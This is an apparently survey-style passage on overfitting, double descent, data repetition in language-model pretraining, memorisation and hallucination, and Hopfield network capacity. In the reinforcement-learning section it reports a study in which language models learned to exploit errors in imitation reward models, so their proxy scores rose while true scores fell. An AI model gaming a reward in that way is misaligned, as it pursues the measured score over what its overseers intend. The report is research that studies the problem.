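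*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) argues that deep networks in practical use mostly show tempered overfitting, which falls between harmless and ruinous. The fitted noise does limited damage that more data doesn't remove. For example, if 10% of the training labels in a two-way choice are wrong, a one-nearest-neighbour model, which copies the label of the closest training example, will copy a wrong label about 10% of the time even with unlimited data. Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, whose test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, also fit this description. In catastrophic overfitting, the damage grows without limit or leaves the model no better than guessing, as in the regression with 50 features.

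The paper also proves that kernel regression, a method that weights training outcomes by their similarity to the new case, can fall into any of the three regimes, depending on how fast the variances shrink. If the i-th variance is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the standard approximation for large samples puts the error on new data at α times the noise variance. The error is therefore 10% above the unavoidable minimum when α = 1.1 and twice the minimum when α = 2, and both cases are tempered. As α approaches 1, the excess error disappears, which is the narrow benign case that Bartlett and colleagues identified. If the variances shrink faster than any power of i, the error grows without limit, because there are too few weak directions to spread the noise across.

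### Measurements of bias and variance

Neal and colleagues measured bias and variance in networks with one hidden layer. For each width, they drew 50 training sets by resampling the original data and trained a network on each. On digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 images, both fell as the networks got wider. They fell even with only 100 training images, where one would expect a large network's predictions to vary most from one training set to another.

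A network's predictions depend on its random starting weights as well as its training data, so Neal and colleagues also split the variance by source. In large networks, the variance due to the starting weights and other randomness in training fell as width increased. The variance due to the choice of training data rose slowly and then levelled off. That rise is consistent with the trade-off, but it was too small to stop total variance from falling.

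In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested modern image classifiers of widely varying widths. They repeatedly split the CIFAR-10 training set in half, trained a 34-layer ResNet on each half and compared the predictions. As the networks got wider, bias fell steadily, but variance rose and then fell. They argue that some graphs by Neal and colleagues show the same rise and fall in variance, although Neal and colleagues describe only the decrease.

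This pattern explains why double descent is sometimes hard to find. Bias was usually much larger than variance, so total error fell as the networks widened. When Yang and colleagues replaced some training labels with random ones, variance grew enough that its peak made total error rise at intermediate widths.

Deeper ResNets, by contrast, had slightly more variance and less bias, as the classical trade-off predicts. The drop in bias was larger, so deeper networks usually did better overall. Yang and colleagues suggest that in extremely deep networks, the added variance might eventually outweigh the reduction in bias.

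They also tested the networks on pictures degraded by blur, noise and weather effects. Bias and variance both grew, but bias accounted for most of the increase in error. Networks trained on separate halves of the data failed in similar ways. This is what we would expect if they had learned the same unreliable cues, but the experiment did not examine which cues they used.

All of these networks classified small images, and Yang and colleagues measured bias against the labels, so their bias figure includes any label noise. The results still refute the general claim that a larger network must have more variance, but they don't show that every large network is past its peak. Belkin and colleagues estimate that a network could need around a billion weights to fit ImageNet exactly, because the dataset has about a million images and a thousand categories. Many ImageNet networks of the time were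 smaller than that, and the U-shaped curve still described them better.

### Is the number of weights the right measure?

Some researchers think double descent does not contradict the classical account, because the number of weights is a poor measure of complexity. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) argues for rethinking parameter counting for this reason.

The random forests tested by Belkin and colleagues show a problem with the horizontal axis, which combines two different changes into one scale of "complexity". The researchers first enlarged a single decision tree until it fitted the data, then added more trees and averaged them. Enlarging the tree makes predictions more sensitive to individual examples, while averaging makes them less so. The plot therefore peaks in the middle, where the researchers switched from enlarging one tree to averaging several.

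In the regression example, each prediction for a new person is a weighted sum of the 50 training outcomes. The sum of the squared weights measures how strongly the prediction depends on individual outcomes, and it averages 50 with 52 features and 0.005 with 10,000. By this measure, the model with 10,000 features is far simpler than the one with 52, and the error rises with complexity, as the classical account predicts.

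*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent to about three decades before Belkin and colleagues named it, and shows it in both a linear model and a ResNet. It adds that on the second descent, larger models fit the training data about as well as smaller ones but can be more compressible, meaning that a shorter description can reproduce them. A model with more weights can therefore compute a simpler function.

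This seems to correctly explain why large models generalise, but it makes the trade-off much less useful. A developer can count weights before training, whereas sensitivity and compressibility depend on what the model has learned. A measure of complexity that nearly equals variance will also rise with variance almost by definition. Neither side supports the older advice that a smaller network is safer because it has less room to overfit.

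Double descent may also matter less in practice than its fame suggests. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because routine techniques such as early stopping remove the peak in test error.

### Inconsistent answers from a single model

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) apply the decomposition to recent language models. They wanted to know whether highly capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Without retraining the model, they gave it each question at least 30 times, varying the random draws and, in some tests, the worked examples in the prompt. Bias here is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Their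 main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of total error due to variance.

One of the formulas is the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the probabilities and the truth. If a model always answers "Russia" when asked about the Bulgarian-born Velkov, its error is 2. All of that is bias, so its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is zero. If another model answers "Russia", "Serbia" and "Ukraine" equally often, its error is also 2, but 1.33 is bias and 0.67 is variance, so its incoherence is one third. Most of the error is still bias, even though the answer keeps changing, because the average answer assigns Bulgaria zero probability.

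Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on tasks that included science questions and software repairs. The models were more incoherent on questions that took them longer to reason through. Such questions are also harder, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but about as accurate.

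Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every kind of question. As model size increased, variance made up a smaller share of the remaining error on easy questions, but its share stayed level or rose on the hardest questions, though the researchers call that trend noisy. They also trained small transformers to imitate a program that searches for the minimum of a function. In those transformers, bias fell much faster with size than variance did.

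Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance in proportion to one over the number of answers and left bias unchanged, as the mathematics predicts. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are likely to fail inconsistently on complex tasks, but they did not test why incoherence grows. They also did not ask models about obscure people's birthplaces, so their figures don't show how much of the error in invented facts is variance.

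### Retraining a model and asking it again

The variance in the trade-off, which Neal and Yang's groups studied, is how much a network's predictions would change if it had learned from other data. Hägele and colleagues instead measured how much one network's answers change while its weights stay the same. A false connection can vary in one of these senses and be stable in the other.

| False connection | After retraining on a new sample | When the same model answers again |
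|---|---|---|
| The initial Q means Peru, at 99% confidence | Disappears or changes | Almost always the same |
| "kov" means Russia, at 80% confidence | Stays | Changes about one time in five |
| "kov" means Russia, at 99% confidence | Stays | Almost always the same |

The rule about Q arose by chance in the training sample, so it is part of the variance between training sets. In another sample, Q might indicate Norway, or nothing. But a model that has learned the rule will keep answering "Peru", and a user who repeats the question may take the consistency as evidence that the answer is right. Averaging the predictions of models trained on different samples would weaken the rule, but averaging many answers from one model would not.

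A retrained model would learn the surname rule again because the pattern exists in the world. Given only the surname, 80% is the right probability for Russia, and the expected squared error of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 is technically noise. For someone checking the answer against Velkov's actual birthplace, the same error counts as bias. Averaging over training sets wouldn't remove it in either case. The model's answers can still vary between attempts unless a developer sets it to always choose the most likely word. That setting would make it answer "Russia" every time without adding any information about Velkov.

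The last row of the table shows the linear model that used middle names to fit the exceptions and, as a result, gave Russia a probability of 99%. This is overfitting, but very little of the resulting error is variance. If the sample had contained 16 or 24 exceptions instead of 20, the model would have given Russia 99.5% or 98%. The excess confidence recurs with every new sample, so it is bias, and it adds about (0.99 − 0.80)² = 0.036 to the squared error. A false connection that survives retraining is therefore not purely an accident of the sample, but overfitting may still have increased the model's confidence in it.

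Users of a large language model can ask it the same question many times at little cost and can learn something from the pattern of its answers. But finding out whether a false connection depends on the training sample requires training the model again on different data. Retraining is easy with small image classifiers, and Neal and colleagues trained 50 for every width they tested, but it is rarely affordable with a frontier language model.

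## Do large language models overfit their training data?

Retraining a frontier model to see which of its errors change is too expensive. A cheaper way to test for overfitting is to compare a model's loss on its training text with its loss on unseen text from the same source, and check whether the loss on unseen text starts to rise as training goes on. Researchers have done this with many small and medium-sized language models. The results depend mostly on how many times a model goes through the same text, which differs greatly between pretraining and the later stages.

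### Reading a corpus once

In a single pass, every batch of text is new when the model reaches it, and the program records the loss before it changes the weights. The weights at step t, written wₜ, therefore depend on earlier batches but not on batch t. If the batches are independent samples from one source, then

E[loss of wₜ on batch t] = expected loss of wₜ on new text

so the training loss is itself an estimate of the test loss. A gap can open only on text the model has already learned from. The finished model would probably do a little better on its own corpus than on new text, but one visit to each passage usually makes little difference.

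Training on the data only once also hinders the process that took the earlier linear model from an 80% guess to 99% confidence. That model had to cancel the surname's effect for each of 20 exceptions, which required training on the same people many times.

Language models are also usually trained on far more tokens than they have weights. The 2022 Chinchilla recipe, a standard guide to using compute efficiently, uses about 20 tokens per weight. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) reports that developers who want small, cheap models now use up to 2,000. With so many tokens per weight, a model can't fit every token exactly, so it probably stays below the interpolation threshold.

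Chance correlations still exist in a corpus that the model reads once. If its only three people with the middle initial Q come from Peru, a single pass keeps the rule about Q weak but supplies no counterexamples. The Chinchilla formula for test loss allows for errors of this sort:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. As Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, E is the unpredictability of language itself, the second term is the cost of a model that is too small, and the third is the cost of too little data. The third term shrinks as D grows but never reaches zero. It covers facts the model never saw as well as accidents it learned, and the formula can't separate them.

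### Repeating the whole corpus

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. Developers therefore have a growing incentive to train models on the same text more than once. Each full pass through the training data is called an epoch.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure the cost. Their largest had 8.7 billion weights. When it made four passes through 44 billion tokens, its loss on held-out text was only 0.5% higher than after one pass through 178 billion. They summarised their results by converting repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

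D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes over the same text are then equivalent to one pass over about 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes are equivalent to one pass over about 10.5 times as much. No amount of repetition is equivalent to more than 16 times as much.

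In this formula, extra passes over the data can stop helping, but they can't make the model worse. Some of the actual runs did get worse, including one with 44 epochs whose test loss rose midway through training. Muennighoff and colleagues left this out of the formula because they expected suitable regularisation to prevent it. Lovelace and colleagues add a separate penalty for it to their formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, so it grows with repetition and with the size of the model relative to its unique data.

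They then tested the advice that follows from each formula. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, Muennighoff's formula recommended a model with 950 million weights and seven epochs, while theirs recommended 2.2 billion weights and three epochs. The larger model did better on held-out text, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.)

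Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared training runs that repeated their data with runs on fresh data and with single passes through the same data. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. Heavy repetition, however, led to overfitting. About a quarter of the repeated runs that had a single-pass counterpart finished with a higher loss than that counterpart.

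Their formula for the extra loss from repeating data, compared with using fresh data at equal compute, is 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte of text. Here z = R × N/U, where R is the number of epochs after the first, N is the number of weights and U is the number of unique tokens. For a model with 20 unique tokens per weight and four epochs, the extra loss is about 0.003, barely above the smallest difference the experiments could detect. With one unique token per weight and 16 epochs, it is about 0.37.

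The formula also resolves a disagreement over whether large models overfit more easily. When Chai and Xiong kept the corpus fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion, because the larger model had less data per weight. When the corpus grew in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs hardly changed.

Developers often repeat only their best sources. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, mixed repeated text from one such source with web text used only once. Loss was lowest at about five repetitions for mathematics and at fewer for Wikipedia, code and medical text. In their mathematical model, repetition reduces the error from facts the language model has only half learned but increases the error from fitting noise, so noisier text should reach its limit after fewer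 repetitions.

### More weight decay and more models

Kim and colleagues studied an extreme case, with only 200 million training tokens but unlimited compute. They mostly used models with 300 million weights, so there was less than one token per weight. With standard settings, training for more epochs kept lowering the training loss, but the loss on held-out text eventually rose. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

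The main remedy was weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The larger models did best with weight decay set to more than 30 times the usual value, and once the penalty was tuned for each size, larger models again outperformed smaller ones. Similarly, Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay tenfold cut their overfitting coefficient by about 70%. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a further benefit from hiding random parts of the input during training.

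Kim and colleagues also trained several models on the same text and averaged their scores. The best loss with standard settings was 3.75. Extrapolating from their results, they estimate that tuned weight decay would lower it to 3.43 with an infinitely large model, and that averaging infinitely many such models would lower it to 3.17. The drop from 3.75 to 3.17 would raise the geometric mean probability of the right next token from 2.4% to 4.2%. An average of only three 300-million-weight models already had a loss below 3.43.

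*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) attributes the late rise in test error to variance, which averaging reduces. However, Kim's models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, so averaging them reduces only the errors that come from those differences. If all the models train on the same three Peruvians, they may all learn the same rule about Q, and averaging would not remove it.

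### Repeating a small part of the corpus

A developer who means to use each document once may still repeat some by accident, because web pages get copied. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them unique and 10% from a small repeated subset. Repeating a large subset a few times or a tiny one a huge number of times did little harm, but the damage peaked between these extremes. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million weights did about as badly on new text as one half its size.

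This peak is a form of double descent. It came when the model had nearly memorised the subset, and Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorising it used up much of the model's capacity. The harm extended well beyond the repeated passages. In one test, the model had to predict a paragraph that appeared 11 times in a row, which should be easy after the first copy. When repeated data made up only 3% of the training data and was repeated the most harmful number of times, models could do as badly on this test as models a third of their size, although their overall loss matched that of a model at most 15% smaller. A model that copies poorly might also misreport names from a document in its prompt, but the experiment did not test that.

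Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with newer designs and training budgets. The worst repetition raised test loss by only 1.0–4.2%. But late in training, a small improvement in loss takes a lot of compute, so their largest model, with 344 million weights, did no better than a run without repetition that used 67% of the compute. The 67% figure is approximate because it is based on only six baseline runs. The most harmful number of repetitions fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model to about 155 for the largest.

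These results are compatible with Muennighoff's finding that four epochs do almost no harm, since four passes through all the data are much milder than 100 passes through a small part of it. But the results also mean the average number of epochs is a poor guide to the risk. Removing exact copies may not be enough either. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) finds that as models become more capable, differently worded texts with the same meaning push the weights in the same direction, much as exact copies would.

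### Memorising without overfitting

A model can store parts of its training text while still getting better at predicting new text. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, tracked both in models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. They counted a token as memorised if it was the model's top prediction given the preceding training text. They defined the start of overfitting as the first epoch in which perplexity on held-out text rose. Larger models generally memorised a greater share of the training set before overfitting began. Models memorised nouns and numbers sooner than verbs and adjectives.

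The count includes tokens that a model could have predicted without seeing the passage, such as "of" after "in spite". A larger model may score higher partly because it is better at predicting English in general. Test loss can still fall while a model memorises. A model that links Velkov's full name to Plovdiv lowers its loss on his biography without affecting its predictions about anyone else, and it can learn general patterns from the same text.

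Vitaly Feldman uses a stricter definition of memorisation in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). A model has memorised an example's label if it predicts that label after training on the full dataset but probably would not if the example had been left out. Feldman argues that the best possible accuracy often requires this kind of memorisation, because many real datasets have a long tail of rare cases.

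Surnames can illustrate the argument. Suppose there are 100,000 rare surnames, each belonging to one person in a million, and that everyone with a given rare surname comes from the same country. In a training set of a million people, about 36,800 of these surnames will appear exactly once, and about 3.7% of new people will have one of them. A model that memorises the one example will get these people's country right, while a model that does not learn from single examples will have to guess.

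In real data, some of those single examples are misprints or exceptions. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, points out that a learner can't tell these from the useful ones. If a tenth of the 36,800 examples are misleading, a model that memorises them all gives the right country for about 90% of the new people to whom they apply and a false one for the rest. It still makes fewer errors than a model that ignores the examples. Such a model has learned thousands of false connections from single examples, but it has not overfitted by the definition used so far, because its error on new data is no higher than necessary.

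It is unclear how far the argument applies to language models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) questions whether the theoretical results carry over to typical datasets, and warns that memorisation can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong. The benefit of memorising rare cases also depends on what they have in common with new ones. For example, a surname seen once may help with a relative of the same name, but a stranger's middle initial will not.

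### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, and developers often make several passes (epochs) through them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers written by people. The loss on held-out answers began to rise after one epoch, but the researchers trained for 16 because human raters preferred the results.

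Both measurements can be right. The loss penalises a model for putting too much probability on its own wording when a person would have phrased a good answer differently, whereas raters judge the answer itself. The test loss of image classifiers also rose while their error rate fell. Extra training may likewise improve a language model's answers but make its probabilities less trustworthy.

More recent work also finds benefits from repetition. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained the 7-billion-weight model Olmo3 on written-out reasoning. For the same number of training steps, many passes through 200 examples gave better reasoning scores than one pass through a larger set, and the model lost less of its general knowledge. Kim and colleagues continued the pretraining of a 3-billion-weight Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text.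 Repeating the text raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 34.5% to 35.8%. None of these tests measured invented facts, and training a model on facts that are new to it may carry other risks.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. The model writes new answers on each pass, so repeating the questions doesn't repeat the text it trains on. The scores can instead cause overfitting. They often come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Ouyang's group found that their reward model could overfit within a single pass because each answer appeared in several comparisons.

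Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model in place of human judgment, trained other reward models to imitate it, and then trained language models to score well on the imitations. Scores from the imitations kept rising, while scores from the original rose and then fell, because the language models had learned to exploit errors in the imitations. Training the imitations on more data reduced the problem, so some of the errors came from having too little data, but others could have been systematic.

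### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a published set of test questions, and it measures generalisation only if the model has not already learned the answers. Questions and answers published on the web can end up in the training text. Researchers call this contamination, and it means the benchmark score partly measures training error.

Developers can also overfit to a benchmark without training on it, by choosing the version of a model that scores best. Suppose 20 versions would each answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, and the benchmark has 1,000 questions. Each score would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 2.4 points too high on average. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so the real effect is usually smaller.

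New questions can reveal both problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned over a thousand questions to match GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set, and models more likely to reproduce the published questions tended to drop further. Many leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

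A drop can also mean that the new questions are harder, which is why the researchers took care to match the difficulty. Small drops may be due to chance. For a model with 80% accuracy, a difference of up to about 3.5 points between two sets of 1,000 questions is unremarkable. A real drop does not prove that contamination made the model worse. If the model has memorised the published answers but solves new problems as well as it otherwise would, contamination has inflated its score without reducing its ability.

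### Models with secret training data

It is well established that language models overfit when they train many times on a small body of text, and researchers can produce or reduce the effect by changing the number of epochs or the weight decay. When pretraining covers most of the corpus one to four times, overfitting is slight on average, unless some documents recur far more often than the rest. In fine-tuning, held-out loss can show overfitting early, while the answers may still be improving. Reinforcement learning can overfit to a reward model's errors even when every answer is new.

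None of the models in these pretraining experiments had more than 13 billion weights. Developers of the leading commercial models generally do not publish the training text or how often each source appears in it, so outsiders can't compare loss on training text with loss on comparable new text. They can use fresh benchmark questions to look for a gap, but only on the subject those questions test.

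Even a developer with full access could miss overfitting that might lead a model to invent a birthplace. Suppose one token in 100,000 gives the birthplace of an obscure person, and overfitting raises the loss on those tokens from 3 to 9. The probability of the right answer would fall from 5% to about 0.01%, but the average loss would rise by only 0.00006, far too little to notice.

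## Does memorisation cause false statements or prevent them?

If a model has stored the fact that Dimitar Velkov was born in Plovdiv, it doesn't need to guess his birthplace from his surname. Memorising should therefore prevent some false statements, and a group of researchers argued in 2024 that models invent facts because they haven't memorised the real ones closely enough. In older experiments on translation and logical inference, however, models made more errors when a question resembled something they had memorised. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments used different kinds of question.

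### Adding a word to a memorised sentence

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted Feldman's definition of memorisation to translation. They trained ten small translation models, each on a different random selection of about 101,000 sentence pairs from a German-English collection of 160,000. A German sentence's memorisation value was the difference in quality between its translations from models that had trained on it and those from models that hadn't.

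They then took the 100 sentences with the highest memorisation values and 100 random others, and put each of 30 common words at the front of each sentence. They counted a hallucination when the original sentence got a reasonable translation but the altered one got a translation with almost nothing in common with it. They found at least one hallucination for 51 of the memorised sentences and 1 of the random ones. For these counts, they measured quality by overlap in short strings of characters. The counts were 42 and 2 when they used overlap in words, and 8 and 4 when they checked only whether the whole translation matched exactly.

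The models tested were the versions that did best on held-out text, so the effect doesn't depend on training for too long. But it's less clear that memorisation caused the hallucinations. The most memorised sentences were odd ones, such as "mjam" repeated four times, paired with "gobble" repeated four times in English. A high memorisation value means that models translated the sentence badly unless they had trained on it. Adding a word to the front creates a sentence that no model has trained on, so one would expect a bad translation anyway. To show that memorisation was the cause, one would have to show that a model that never trained on the original translates the altered sentence better.

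A second experiment in the same paper is better evidence of harm. The researchers added 21,000 wrong pairs to the training set, about 12% of the total. In one version, each of 21 English sentences appeared 1,000 times, always paired with a different, unrelated German sentence. The model then translated 21 German sentences that were not in the training set. It hallucinated on nine of them, and eight of its translations were exact copies of English sentences from the training set. It translated one German sentence about an unpleasant situation as a football player's remark about a victory. A model trained without the wrong pairs hallucinated on none of the 21. The effect was smaller from English to German, with two hallucinations out of 21.

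In another version, each of the 21 wrong sentences was always paired with the same sentence. The model learned all the wrong pairs perfectly, and its score on ordinary test sentences was no worse than before. When models translated a million new English sentences, an automatic check flagged 7,280 outputs from the model whose repeated sentences had many partners and 12 from the model whose repeated sentences had one. The check looks partly for repeated outputs, so it is better at catching the first model's errors. A memorised error seems to spread mainly when training has tied it to many different inputs.

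These models had 42 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) later triggered hallucinations in English-Chinese translation by capitalising words at random. This supports the finding that small changes to the input can cause hallucinations, but it does not support the link with memorisation.

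### Conclusions that a model already accepts

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) studied three much larger models, LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, which are now several generations old. They gave each model a premise and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas. They then replaced the premise with a random one about the same person and place, such as "George Bush resided in Texas", so that the conclusion no longer followed.

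In a separate prompt, they asked each model whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown. They took "true" as a sign that the conclusion was "attested", meaning that it had appeared in some form in the training text. The three models were respectively 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to say wrongly that a conclusion followed if the model had called it true. A manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises did support the conclusion, so a few of the answers counted as wrong were right.

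Another test changed the names in each inference without changing its logic. "India exports tons of rice" implies "India exports rice", and the inference remains valid if Helsinki replaces India and Granny Smith apples replace rice. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of valid inferences with the original names, 66.5% with rare names and only 55.3% with common ones. When the researchers substituted real names, the other two models also did worst with common ones. McKenna and colleagues conclude that models use names to retrieve stored statements, and that they are worse at drawing new inferences about things they have read a lot about. Instructing the models to ignore what they had stored made little difference.

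The effect on accuracy could be severe. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect), GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on questions where attestation pointed to the right answer and 10.8 where it pointed to the wrong one.

Most of these errors are unsupported statements rather than false ones. George Bush is a politician from Texas, for example, but the fact that he lives there does not show that he is a politician. The distinction matters especially when someone wants an answer from a particular document. A model asked about one company's staff rules might give a rule from its training data instead.

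However, the researchers did not search the training text, and a model could judge a sentence true because it sounds plausible, without having stored it. The experiments show that information from pretraining overrode the premise, but not how much of that information was memorised sentences. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) treats the bias as established and tries to use it by having the model generate factual variants of the question and taking the answers as extra evidence.

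### The argument for fitting facts more closely

Li, Consul and colleagues (2024) argue in *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization* that hallucination comes from too little memorisation. They work at Lamini, and the paper promotes the company's "memory tuning" method.

Their argument starts from the usual practice of training on each text once, which left Llama 2 7B with an average loss of about 1.75, equivalent to a typical probability of 17% for the right next token. If the model spreads the remaining probability over similar tokens, it will sometimes pick a wrong one. If training continues until the loss on a fact is close to zero, almost no probability remains for wrong answers.

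A model does need a very close fit to reproduce exact facts. Suppose it must reproduce a 32-character product code one character at a time. If it gives each correct character a probability of 95%, it gets the whole code right only 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 99.9% per character, it succeeds 97% of the time. But the average loss of 1.75 is a poor measure of how well a model fits particular facts. Much of that loss comes from words that nobody could predict, and a model with that average may still have a loss near zero when it names the capital of France.

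In their main experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with random 32-character strings. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. After 100 passes through the data, the training loss was near zero, and the model's answers to unrelated questions were mostly unchanged. The experiment repeats Zhang and colleagues' random-label test on a language model, but the network had already learned a great deal before it saw the random answers.

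The paper's evidence consists of training curves and six sample answers. The paper states that models with 0% and 100% accuracy at exact recall had about the same score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but it reports neither score and does not measure how often the models hallucinate. Two of the six answers count against its thesis. Asked when a man climbed a tower of the Golden Gate Bridge, the model named the right tower but gave a random string in place of the year, because it had exactly fitted training data that were wrong. Asked a question about ribs that it had not memorised, it cited a journal study for the false claim that men have more ribs than women.

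So the experiment shows that a model can learn chosen facts exactly with little obvious damage elsewhere. This is useful to a company with a fixed list of facts that its model must get right. Li and colleagues also conclude that missing data, conflicting data and random sampling aren't sufficient to explain hallucination. That doesn't follow, because a test of what a model can learn in 100 passes can't show why it makes mistakes about facts that appeared once or never in its training data.

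They estimate that training a model with 400 billion weights for 100 passes through its corpus would take three months on 350,000 processors and use $68 million of electricity. Their alternative stores facts in a million small adapters and trains only those it selects for each fact.

### Overload in a Hopfield network

Storing more facts helps only while there is room for them. A much simpler kind of network shows what can go wrong when there isn't. John Hopfield described it in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982) as a memory that recovers a whole pattern from part of it. It has N units, each with the value +1 or −1, and every unit connects to every other. To store P patterns, one sets the weight between units i and j to

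wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢξⱼ

where ξᵢ is the value of unit i in a pattern and the sum runs over all P patterns. Units that usually agree get a positive weight, and units that usually differ get a negative one. For recall, the network starts from a partial or damaged pattern. Each unit then takes the sign of the weighted sum of the others, again and again, until nothing changes.

When the network is in a stored pattern, the weighted sum at each unit is the unit's correct value plus interference from the other patterns. If the patterns are random, the interference is roughly Gaussian with mean zero and variance P/N, where P is the number of patterns and N is the number of units. A unit flips to the wrong value if the interference opposes its correct value and is larger than 1 in size. With 1,000 units and 50 patterns, this happens to about four units in a million. With 138 patterns, it happens to about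 four in a thousand, and every wrong unit adds to the interference at the others.

Slightly above that load, errors cause more errors and recall collapses. *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics* derives a limit of about 0.138 patterns per unit. Hopfield's own estimate was 0.15, according to the tutorial *Learning About Learning* (2026). An overloaded network can no longer retrieve any of its patterns because false memories multiply uncontrollably, according to *High-Capacity Quantum Associative Memories* (2015).

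One can build a false memory from three random patterns by giving each unit the value it has in at least two of them. The result agrees with each pattern on about 75% of the units, whereas unrelated patterns agree on 50%. If we ignore interference, the weighted sum at each unit is half the sum of its three stored values, which has the same sign as the majority. The blend is therefore stable, like a real memory. If the patterns were descriptions of three people, the network could settle on a description of someone who resembles all three but doesn't exist.

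Blends like this can arise even when the network stores only a few patterns. Storing more patterns than the network can hold adds many more false memories, and *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) cites work that found their number grows exponentially past this limit. *Learning About Learning* compares the effect to seeing a familiar face and recalling a random person.

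### How much a language model can store

At its limit, a Hopfield network with 1,000 units holds 138 patterns of 1,000 bits each in about 500,000 weights, or 0.28 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on artificial facts and found a limit of 2 bits per weight. They calculate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

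Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random data, which has no general pattern to learn, and estimated that models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same approach with random labels and found only about 0.8, so the figure evidently depends on the material and the model. Facts are even harder to count. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

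Even so, the estimates are good enough to test the claim by Li and colleagues at Lamini that 2 billion extra weights could store at least a billion facts precisely. At 2 bits per weight, each fact would get 4 bits, enough to pick one of 16 equally likely answers. A random code of 32 letters and digits takes about 165 bits, so the same weights could hold only about 24 million of them. Lamini's claim relies on the theorem by Zhang and colleagues about fitting arbitrary labels, which allows weights of unlimited precision, but computers store weights with limited precision.

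Their experiment with random codes as answers came nowhere near the adapter's capacity. A thousand codes contain about 165,000 bits, while an adapter with 10 million weights could hold about 20 million bits at 2 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per weight for an adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B and notes that the true capacity may be higher.

However, a model trained on a corpus of 20 tokens per weight could store only 0.18 bits per token, even at the highest of these estimates, so it must leave out most of the detail. At 2,000 tokens per weight, it could store only 0.0018 bits per token.

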